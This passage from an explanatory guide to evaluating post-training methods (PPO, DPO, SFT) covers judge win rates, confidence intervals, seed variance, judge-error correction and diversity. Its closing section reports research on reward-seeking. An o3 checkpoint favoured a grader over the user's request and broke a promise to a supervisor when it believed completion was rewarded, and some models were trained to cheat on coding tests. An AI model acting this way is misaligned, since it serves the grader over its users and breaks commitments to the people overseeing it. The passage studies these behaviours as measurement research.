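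Zhang and Ranganath compared such predictions with real training runs on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the same model judge to label the pairs and to score the results. SFT performed about as predicted, and so did DPO with a strong KL constraint. RLHF did much worse than predicted, even when they replaced the learned reward model with the judge. The most likely cause is poor optimization, which fits the earlier evidence that PPO often needs careful tuning.

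### Judging the example study

The example study compares PPO with DPO on fresh samples, using 1,000 test prompts and three seeds per arm. Its researchers can settle the following choices on the validation prompts, before looking at any test answers:

1. Tune the sampling temperature for each arm, or use the one that users will get.
2. Choose a test judge from a different model family from the one that labelled the preference pairs, and fix its instructions.
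3. Have the judge compare PPO with DPO directly, in both orders, and count a changed answer as a tie. With seeds matched one to one, this takes 6,000 judgements.
4. Compare each arm with the SFT model in the same way.
5. Report wins, losses and ties, the win rate with ties as half, the average answer lengths and a length-controlled win rate.
6. Have at least two people judge the same random sample of 300 PPO and DPO answer pairs, and report their win rate beside the model judge's.

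If the uncorrected and length-controlled win rates favour different arms, the paper should report this and include examples of the longer answers, so that readers can decide whether the extra text is useful.

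## Deciding whether a difference is real

Suppose the judge in the example study compares fresh samples and prefers PPO's answer to DPO's on 53% of prompts. PPO may be better, or the result may be due to chance. PPO might have done less well on a different set of 1,000 test prompts, and training with other seeds might have produced a worse model. Testing on more prompts reduces the first source of error, but only training more runs reduces the second. The error bars in most papers account only for the choice of prompts, not for variation between training runs.

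### Chance in the test prompts

Score each prompt 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. With W wins and L losses on n prompts, the average score is d = (W − L)/n, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is

SE = √( [(W + L)/n − d²] / n )

The range d ± 1.96 × SE is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value. If ties count as half a win, the win rate is 0.5 + d/2, so its interval is half as wide.

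Xu, Fu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on 100 prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO had 42 wins and 30 losses, so d is 12 points, with an interval from −4 to 28. PPO's win rate is 56%, and plausibly between 48% and 64%. Human judges gave PPO 45 wins and 29 losses, for a win rate of 58% and an interval that still just includes 50%.

A quick test is to ignore the ties and calculate z = (W − L)/√(W + L), where W and L are the numbers of wins and losses. If the two models are equally good, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. GPT-4's verdicts give z = 12/√72 = 1.4 and the human verdicts give 1.9, both below 1.96.

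The same test works for benchmarks with right and wrong answers, where it's called McNemar's test. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, and A gets 620 right and B gets 580. If A alone was right on 90 and B alone on 50, the other 860 questions don't favour either model. The paired interval for the 4-point difference runs from 1.7 to 6.3 points, which excludes zero. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a wider interval, from −0.3 to 8.3, which includes zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting question-level differences, with their standard errors, whenever a paper compares models. Readers can't run this test if a paper publishes only the two averages.

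Treating repeated judgements of one prompt as independent can also make the standard error too small. The example study's main comparison has 6,000 judgements, six on each of 1,000 prompts (three seeds in two orders). If two judgements on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is √(1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9 times the one that assumes 6,000 independent results. The simple remedy is to average the six scores for each prompt and treat the 1,000 averages as the data. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, cites evidence that the correct standard error can be more than three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small.

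### How many prompts a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of untied prompts needed to tell a win rate of p from 50% is

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

At p = 0.6, this gives 194 prompts. At p = 0.55, it gives about 780, because halving the gap between p and 0.5 roughly quadruples the number. If 30% of comparisons end in ties, the study needs 194/0.7 ≈ 277 prompts to get 194 untied comparisons.

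Judge errors shrink the measured gap between two models. If a judge agrees with people 70% of the time, whichever model they prefer, a true win rate of 60% appears as 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. Distinguishing 54% from 50% takes about 1,220 prompts.

| True win rate | Judge always right | Right 85% of the time | Right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 85 | 176 | 540 |
| 60% | 194 | 400 | 1,220 |
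| 55% | 780 | 1,600 | 4,900 |

Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts per comparison from a standard calculation for 80% power, which is about enough to detect a true win rate of 60% with a perfect judge. But they put their judge's accuracy at 70%, which lowers the power for that win rate to about 20%. With this judge, an algorithm would need to beat the SFT model on about 75% of prompts for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

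On summarization, the gap between DPO's 69% win rate and PPO's 58% is larger than the random choice of prompts would usually produce (z = 2.3, treating the two scores as separate samples). The smaller gap between GRPO's 75% and DPO's 69% could be due to chance (z = 1.3). The 17 algorithms form 136 pairs, so even if all of them were equally good, about seven pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. The win rates also come from the best runs of a sweep, and the paper reports no repeats with new seeds.

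GRPO's 75% is higher than expected from a judge that errs 30% of the time in both directions. On average, such a judge would give a model at most 70%, even if people always preferred that model. The extra five points could be luck, but the judge may also have been more accurate on these pairs, or more likely to err in GRPO's favour. A single accuracy figure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

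### Correcting for the judge's errors

Several recent methods combine many model judgements with a small set of human ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a 1978 formula by Rogan and Gladen for imperfect screening tests. Let θ be the share of prompts on which people prefer model A, and p the share on which the judge does. When people prefer A, the judge agrees with probability q₁. When they prefer B, it agrees with probability q₀. Then

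p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), so θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge prefers A in 58% of comparisons (p = 0.58). In a human-labelled sample, the judge agrees with 80% of the human preferences for A (q₁ = 0.8) and 60% of those for B (q₀ = 0.6). The corrected win rate is (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₁ + q₀ − 1) = 0.18/0.4 = 45%, so A is the weaker model. Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies any error in p by 2.5, and estimating q₀ and q₁ from a sample adds further error.

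Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how much the judge's win rate exceeds the human one on the labelled prompts, and subtracts that excess from the judge's win rate on the unlabelled prompts. If the judge favours A on 59% of the labelled prompts and people favour A on 47%, the excess is 12 percentage points, and a judge win rate of 58% on the unlabelled prompts becomes 46%. A refinement, PPI++, starts from the human win rate and adds λ times the difference between the judge's win rates on the unlabelled and labelled prompts, which here gives 47% + λ(58% − 59%). If the judge is poor, λ is near zero and the judge hardly affects the estimate.

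Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI gives narrower intervals than the Rogan-Gladen formula, and that no standard method beats a well-tuned PPI++ for win rates. They tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 served as the judge. In each of 1,000 trials, they kept 10% of the human votes and built 90% intervals.

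| Method | Intervals containing the true win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the pair and judge | |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76–96 points |
| PPI | Slightly over 90% | 35–44 points |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27–30 points |

The uncorrected judge can thus give a narrow interval that misses the true value every time. The table omits the interval from the human votes alone, which would be a useful comparison. The usual formula gives that interval a width of 24 to 26 points for 41 to 49 votes, so the judges added no precision in this test. They were too inaccurate, with q₀ + q₁ between 1.1 and 1.5 for most pairs, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect.

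Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone only when the judge is right at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited model judgements. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where the judging was easier, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

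PPI++ has no such threshold. For two evenly matched models, it can reduce the variance of the human result by up to (2q − 1)², where q is the judge's accuracy. The maximum reduction is 16% for a judge that is right 70% of the time and 49% for one that is right 85% of the time. In the example study, 300 human-labelled pairs alone would give a win rate to within ±5.7 points. Adding the judge's verdicts on the other 700 prompts would narrow this to ±5.3 with the 70% judge and ±4.6 with the 85% judge. Using only the judge's verdicts on all 1,000 prompts would give ±3.1, but the win rate itself could be wrong by more than that.

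The two papers disagree about which correction to use when the human labels come from a different comparison. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the true win rate differs between the labelled and unlabelled sets, while their formula stays correct as long as the judge's error rates don't change. But in Chen and colleagues' data, those rates did seem to change. When people preferred the other model to Claude, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed 74% of the time if that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 44% if it was Qwen3. These figures come from few votes, but they are a reason not to use labels from a DPO–SFT comparison to correct a PPO–DPO one. The disagreement doesn't apply if the labels are a random sample from the comparison being corrected, and PPI++ is the better choice in that case.

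No statistical method can replace the human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that, in the regression model people would naturally use, the comparisons contain no information about how much of an apparent advantage is real quality and how much is the judge's bias, so the split depends entirely on the model's assumptions. If one arm writes longer answers and wins more often, measuring how much of its lead comes from quality requires either trusted labels or a test that varies the presentation of the same content.

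### Chance in the training run

The seed usually controls the order of the training examples and, in reinforcement learning, the sampling of responses. It also sets the starting values of any newly added weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured the seed's effect by repeating one recipe and changing only the seed. The variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that papers usually quote. The team had been comparing recipes on differences smaller than this variation between runs.

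Researchers can't safely assume that the spread across random seeds will be the same for another method or task. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models along five post-training paths with three seeds each. The typical standard deviation of its agreement score, which measures how often a model takes one party's side, ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed, but its effect on later GRPO training varied. On older language-understanding tests, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found variances as high as 18 across five seeds, or a standard deviation of over 4 percentage points.

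With S seeds per arm, a simple formula combines both kinds of chance:

total SE = √( SE_prompts² + SD_seeds² / S )

SE_prompts is the standard error calculated after averaging each prompt's score over the seeds, as above, and SD_seeds is the standard deviation of the win rate across pairs of runs. The formula slightly overestimates the uncertainty because SD_seeds also includes some of the prompt noise. The table assumes that SD_seeds is 2.5 points and that, with 1,000 prompts, prompt noise alone would give a standard error of 1.6 points.

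| Seeds per arm | Total SE with 1,000 prompts | Total SE with 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 3 | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |

With one seed, using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the error. A single-seed study also can't estimate SD_seeds, the standard deviation across seeds, so its reported error leaves out the larger part of the total.

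Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the interval needs a larger multiplier than 1.96. Suppose three pairs of PPO and DPO runs give PPO win rates of 52%, 55% and 58%. The standard deviation is 3 points, which contributes 1.7 points to the standard error. If the prompts contribute 1.3, the two combine in quadrature to 2.2. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard adjustment for small samples, raises the multiplier to about 2.6, and the interval runs from 49% to 61%. PPO won with every seed, but the interval includes 50%, so the result doesn't rule out that the methods are equal.

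### Twenty variants of DPO

Li tried to account for both seed variation and multiple comparisons in a study of about 240 training runs. The study covers eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, plus the five-seed experiment with DPO and 19 variants. Li compared each variant's mean accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems with DPO's, using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances.

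Nineteen independent tests at the 5% level would have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a result counted as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/19 = 0.0026. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods are really equal.)

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
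|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Only SimPO passes the Bonferroni-corrected threshold, and it performs worse than DPO. The more lenient Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections give the same result. Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains of about one percentage point, and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

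Five runs per arm can't support such a strong conclusion. With that many runs, a t-test has 80% power only for differences of about 2.0 standard deviations, or about 3.4 after the Bonferroni correction. With DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 points, these are 4.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Li states that the design has 80% power to detect differences of one percentage point, or 0.8 standard deviations, but the power for 0.8 standard deviations is about 20% before correction and 2% after it. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 80 seeds per arm, even with no correction.

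The 95% interval for ORPO's advantage is 1.3 to 6.9 points without the correction and about −2 to 10 points with it. Because the corrected interval includes zero, the advantage is no longer statistically significant. But the interval also includes large gains, so the result doesn't show that ORPO has no advantage.

To show that two methods perform equally well, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and check that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within it. None of Li's variants could have passed this test easily. Even the hinge-loss variant, whose mean was 0.1 points from DPO's, had an interval from −2.7 to +2.9.

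### Seeds that changed nothing

Li also found that many of the study's seeds had no effect. PyTorch, the training library, shuffles data with a component called DistributedSampler, which uses a seed of 0 unless the code passes it another. Li's code didn't, so every supervised or offline run saw the examples in the same order. Runs with different seeds produced identical models, and DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, for example, scored exactly 51.18% three times.

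After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at that size.

| Method | Original score | Scores with three working seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 |

The order of the averages stayed the same, which supports the main ranking at this size. But the original SimPO score was nearly 5 points above its new average, an error that the three identical runs did not reveal.

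The repair was incomplete. Li didn't retrain the 7-billion-parameter models, so each method has in effect one run at that size. In the experiment with 20 loss functions, 12 had byte-identical final training losses across all five seeds. Their accuracies still varied, with standard deviations of at least 0.6 points, although identical models that always choose the most likely token should give nearly identical answers. The paper doesn't explain this variation, so it is unclear whether the p-values for those loss functions measure differences between training runs.

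Checking for this bug takes minutes. After a few steps, two short runs should have different losses if their seeds differ and nearly the same losses if their seeds match.

### SimPO's settings

SimPO is the only variant with a significant result, and Li's settings for it differ widely from the recommended ones. Its loss for a preference pair is

−log σ( β × Δ − γ )

where Δ is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's, and γ is a target margin. The method's original paper, *SimPO* (2024), searched β from 2.0 to 2.5 and γ from 0.3 to 1.6. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) tuned the method independently and recommends β of 1.0 or 1.5 with γ around 1.2. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while describing the variants' settings as published defaults.

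The target is reached when βΔ equals γ. That takes a gap of 0.5 per token with the recommended β = 2 and γ = 1, but a gap of 5 with Li's settings, which means making each token of the chosen response about 148 times as likely, on average, as each token of the rejected one. The weight on a pair also falls much more slowly with Li's settings. As the gap grows from 0 to 1, the weight drops from 0.73 to 0.27 with the recommended settings, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 with Li's. Training would therefore keep widening the gap on pairs that the model already separates well, which could easily damage its answers.

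So Li's significant result shows that SimPO with β = 0.1 performs badly at this size, but it is weak evidence about SimPO as its inventors use it. Li argues that tuning each variant probably wouldn't change the overall conclusion. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned β for ASFT, another loss without a reference model, its win rate rose by 43 points.

### Answer format and the reversal at 7 billion parameters

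In Li's comparison of five offline methods, SFT ranked first and SimPO last at 1.5 billion parameters, and the two swapped places at 7 billion. These rankings use a score that counts an answer only if it appears in a required format. Li also reports a flexible score, which accepts a number in other formats.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
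| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible scoring, SimPO moves only from fifth place to fourth, and DPO is the best method at 7 billion parameters. SFT still falls from first to last. The reversal between SFT and DPO is therefore fairly robust to the scoring rule, but SimPO's rise to first place depends on it.

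Flexible scoring may also be unfair to SimPO. If a model gives its answer in the right format and then keeps writing, the flexible scorer can pick up a later number and mark the problem wrong when the strict scorer would mark it right. A fairer rule would take the first complete answer in any format. Even on the strict score, SimPO leads DPO by only 2 points on 1,319 problems at 7 billion parameters. That difference could be due to chance when the two scores are treated as separate samples (z = 1.4), even before accounting for variation between random seeds.

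The 3-billion-parameter results almost entirely reflect format. The untrained model scored 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible scoring. SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%. DPO and SimPO also lowered the flexible score, each by at least 20 points. A reader who saw only the strict scores would think SFT had improved the model's mathematics.

This also weakens the evidence that size caused the reversal. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models only with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights, and trained the smaller models in full. To separate the effect of LoRA from that of size, Li trained 3-billion-parameter models both ways and found little difference. But the strict score at that size mostly measures formatting, so it could have missed a difference in mathematical ability.

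### Other tasks

A result can fail to carry over to another task even at the same model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li's five main methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.5 on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, and by 0.5 on the average of three general reasoning tests. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods on MATH is probably noise, although Li treats SimPO's rise from last on GSM8K to second on MATH as part of a reversal.

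Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters only on the task the models were trained on. That may hold for Li's models, which were trained only on school mathematics. But *SimPO* reports large differences between algorithms on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, after training on general preference data.

| Method | GSM8K, Mistral base setup | GSM8K, Mistral instruct setup |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28.1 | 40.5 |
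| RRHF | 4.8 | 37.8 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 |

On a task outside their training data, the scores of the nine preference methods tested (five are shown here) spanned 37 points in the base setup and 5 in the instruct setup, where ORPO fell from first place to eighth. Part of the spread may again come from answer format, since the paper gives mismatched chat templates as a possible cause of the drops in mathematics. Either way, a study that plans to recommend an algorithm should test it on at least two tasks and two starting models, including a model of the size people will use.

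### Planning the example study

With three seeds, 1,000 prompts and the spreads assumed above, the example study has 80% power only if PPO's win rate over DPO on fresh samples is at least about 57%. Ten seeds and 4,000 prompts would lower that threshold to about 53%. Judge errors would raise both thresholds. If the team can run only three seeds, it should say in advance that it can detect only large differences.

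1. Name one main comparison before training. Treat the others as secondary and correct them with Holm's method, which tests the smallest of k p-values against 0.05/k, the next against 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until one fails.
2. Confirm that changing the seed changes the training loss.
3. Have the judge compare two runs of the same arm with different seeds. A result far from 50% shows how large a difference the seed alone can make.
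4. Average the judgements for each prompt, then combine the prompt and seed errors in one interval.
5. Correct the judge's win rate with PPI++, using the 300 human-labelled pairs.
6. Publish the score of every seed on every prompt, so that others can run paired tests.
7. If the difference isn't significant, report the interval, and claim equality only if it lies within a margin fixed beforehand.

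## Measures other than win rates

A model can win most comparisons and still refuse harmless requests, give nearly the same answer every time it is asked, or have lost some programming ability. A win rate doesn't measure the size of each win, and it is barely affected by failures that are rare in the test prompts or visible only across many answers.

### Average reward

Suppose a reward model scores two arms against the same opponent on 100 prompts, and the higher score always wins.

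| Arm | Wins | Losses | Win rate | Average reward minus the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91, each by 0.5 | 9, each by 10 | 91% | −0.4 |
| B | 89, each by 3 | 11, each by 1 | 89% | +2.6 |

A method can win more often than another and still have a lower average reward if its wins are narrow and its losses severe. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a Bradley-Terry example in which labellers almost always prefer answers that agree with the user, even though those answers have a lower average reward because a few are extremely bad.

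A table in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems to show this pattern in real training runs. The paper compared two ways of collecting pairs for iterative DPO. One arm drew both responses from the latest policy, and the other drew one of them from the starting model. After three rounds, the first arm had a win rate of 91.2% and an average reward of −2.63, and the second had 89.4% and −0.02.

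The two rewards are probably swapped. The first arm is ordinary iterative DPO, which has a reward of −0.02 and a win rate of 91.3% after three rounds in the paper's main results. Chen and colleagues also write that the rewards changed much more between the second and third rounds in the first arm than in the second arm, which is true only if the figures are swapped. With the figures corrected, the arm with the higher win rate also has the higher reward.

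The corrected figures still show why average reward is worth reporting. The win rates differ by only 1.8 points, while the rewards differ by 2.6 units. If every pair of answers had a 2.6-unit gap and the scores followed the Bradley-Terry model, the better arm would win 93% of direct comparisons. The win rates reflect little of this difference because they are measured against the starting model, which is a very weak opponent.

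One wildly wrong score can move the average reward, so a study should report the median and the worst 5% of scores beside the mean. Reward models also use different scales, so it helps to subtract the SFT model's average score on the same prompts from each score, then divide by the standard deviation of the SFT model's scores.

### Which reward model should do the scoring

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style guide, warns against evaluating a policy only with the reward model used to train it, because overoptimization inflates that model's scores. A held-out reward model avoids part of this problem. It should be trained on different preference pairs and start from a different base model, so that it shares fewer errors with the first.

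Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that in practice the same people supply the preferences in training and in evaluation, so switching to another judge creates a mismatch that rarely occurs in real use. That argument is fair for experiments on how efficiently an algorithm learns from a given source of preferences. But the source in their experiments was a reward model, and a team that wants answers people like needs to know whether the gains hold under a different judge. In this case, the methods ranked in the same order under both judges. DPO and two newer methods had win rates of 91.3%, 91.8% and 92.4% with the training judge, and 36.1%, 38.2% and 40.1% on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

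### Correct answers, safety and refusals

Judges can prefer a confident wrong answer, so a study needs some tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests. In Chen and colleagues' study, the method that did best in chat comparisons led on only four of nine academic tasks, and DPO led on three. A study should report scores for each skill separately, because an average can hide a large drop in one skill, as happened with coding in the Apertus team's 70-billion-parameter run.

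Measuring safety requires two sets of prompts. Researchers use harmful requests to measure how often the model complies, and harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, to measure how often it refuses. The second set is needed because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first. When Xu, Fu and colleagues trained a model with PPO on safety preferences alone, its helpfulness collapsed.

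An ordinary test set contains too few such prompts to reveal either failure. Even if a model gives no unsafe answers to a dedicated set of 300 harmful requests, its true rate of unsafe answers could be about 1%.

### Unfamiliar prompts and variety

The best-known study of generalization and diversity has a design still worth copying, though its old models make it mostly of historical interest now. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT, best-of-16 and PPO using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. For summarization, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. They chose these models' settings using only prompts like those in training, as a developer who can't foresee users' requests would have to. For instruction following, they tested existing models on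 new instructions like those in training, on AlpacaEval, and on instructions with several dependent steps.

GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer. On summarization, best-of-16 did best and SFT worst on both posts and news articles, and all three methods lost about the same amount when moving from posts to articles. On instructions, PPO did best. It scored higher than SFT on unfamiliar prompts, but the only clear evidence that it also generalized better came from the hardest shift, to multi-step prompts, where its score dropped much less than SFT's.

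Comparing GPT-4's judgments with human ratings leaves the news result in doubt. On a sample of 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred PPO's summary to the reference 24% of the time and SFT's 8% of the time, while human raters preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. Kirk and colleagues describe the agreement as good, but the human ratings showed no advantage for PPO. The sample is too small to determine whether PPO has one.

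To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and calculated three scores:

- the share of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length
- the average difference in meaning, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the summaries
- logical variety, which rises when sentences from different summaries contradict each other and falls when one implies another

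Each score was calculated for several answers to one prompt and for single answers to many prompts. The table gives the results for OPT with 6.7 billion parameters, the largest model in a second set of experiments.

| Score | SFT, one prompt | PPO, one prompt | SFT, many prompts | PPO, many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
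| Logical variety | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

PPO's summaries of the same post were nearly identical, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as SFT's. With LLaMA, PPO's summaries also became slightly less varied across posts, and logical variety hardly differed between the methods.

The RLHF objective explains much of this loss. Its optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), and Kirk and colleagues used β = 0.05. If two summaries' rewards differ by 0.2, people prefer the better one 55% of the time under Bradley-Terry. If the SFT model writes both equally often, the optimal policy writes the better one about e^(0.2/0.05) ≈ 55 times as often as the other, which is 98% of the time it writes either.

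A larger β should therefore restore diversity, but in their runs it reduced diversity further and lowered quality. They don't explain this result, but if a policy moves further from the reference when the penalty for doing so rises, it probably hasn't reached its optimum. PPO's measured loss of diversity may therefore come partly from poor optimization.

Lost variety matters in story writing and in any system that generates several answers and keeps the best, but not when writing a single summary. Suppose model P always solves the same 50 of 100 problems, while model S has a 40% chance of solving each of 90 problems on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, P solves 50 and S solves about 36. With 16 attempts and a reliable checker, P still solves 50 and S solves about 90. A study of checkable tasks should report success rates for both one attempt and several.

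These diversity scores work best on short answers. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in the scores on instruction following, where answers are longer and PPO's tend to be the longest. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of whole outputs, so neither measure can replace the other.

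### Does policy-gradient training forget less than SFT?

Training can also damage skills the model already had. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls this loss the alignment tax and reports that mixing the original pretraining objective into RLHF reduces it substantially. It also says that RLHF can damage calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right.

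SFT is likely to forget more than PPO because it trains on whatever responses the dataset contains, including ones the model would almost never generate. Making those responses likely can require large changes to the weights. PPO only adjusts the probabilities of responses that the policy already samples. Recent results for preference training are consistent with this expectation. In the experiments of Geng and colleagues and in *Olmo 3*, SFT on the chosen responses made a model worse, while DPO on pairs containing the same responses improved it.

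Neither result isolates the effect of policy-gradient training, though. Both used DPO on stored responses, so training on the model's own samples can't explain the advantage over SFT. One possible explanation is that DPO keeps the model near a reference model, while ordinary SFT doesn't. Another is poor examples, because SFT trains the model to copy a weak response, while DPO trains it only to prefer that response to a weaker one. Preference training can also make a model lose skills. DPO lowered *Olmo 3*'s score on following precise instructions, and the recovery during reinforcement learning is evidence of retention only if that stage didn't train the skill.

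Theory doesn't yet settle whether RLHF generalizes better than SFT. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a linear reward model and data that cover the relevant features, the bound on RLHF's generalization error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples. But it proves no matching result for SFT to compare this with.

An experiment can separate these explanations by adding an SFT arm that trains on the best of 16 responses from the SFT model. If that arm forgets as little as PPO, the source of the responses matters more than the loss function. The comparison also has to match the arms on new-task performance, since an arm that has barely learned anything will have forgotten little. Plotting the score on earlier skills against the score on the new task, with one point per checkpoint, shows how much each method forgets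 for the same gain.

### Good answers for the wrong reason

Every measure so far scores a model's behavior under test conditions. A model that optimizes for what its developers want and one that optimizes for the grader's approval will give the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. A preference judge sees only the answers, so it can't tell the two models apart.

A post by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives an example in which the user's request conflicted with what the grader rewarded. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

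Stating the grader's wishes in a prompt is an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognize it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, instead trained the beliefs into the model:

1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards one coding style, such as list comprehensions, and users prefer the opposite, for-loops.
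2. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and another on a set with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each party wanted, never how a model behaved.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how often each used list comprehensions.

If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The documents name both the grader and the users because, if they mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might infer that users want the same thing.

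They applied this test to four checkpoints of one o3 reinforcement learning run without safety training. It covered three coding styles and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Changes were much smaller in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

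A second experiment put honesty in conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Documents: the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint would have seemed more honest than the early one if it had been tested only while it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so most of the gap comes from its becoming honest when it believed that honesty was rewarded.

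The method passed several checks. It mostly identified the right party in models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The average gap in the grader's favour also rose in two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests, from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

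The main result comes from a single training run, and the document training may have changed the models in other ways. The researchers also had to refine their documents repeatedly to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model could mean that the beliefs didn't take hold. They didn't compare training methods. Their results show the grader's influence growing during one reinforcement learning run, but not whether DPO or SFT would have had less of this effect.

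A comparison of methods could run the test on each arm's final model. With one pair of parties and three coding styles, this requires six extra training runs per model, each on about 20 million tokens. In the example study, DPO trains on 20,000 pairs of 500-token responses, which is also 20 million tokens, so testing one model would take more compute than training the DPO arm. The test makes most sense for large models trained heavily against automatic graders and is optional for a small study.

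### A standard set of measures

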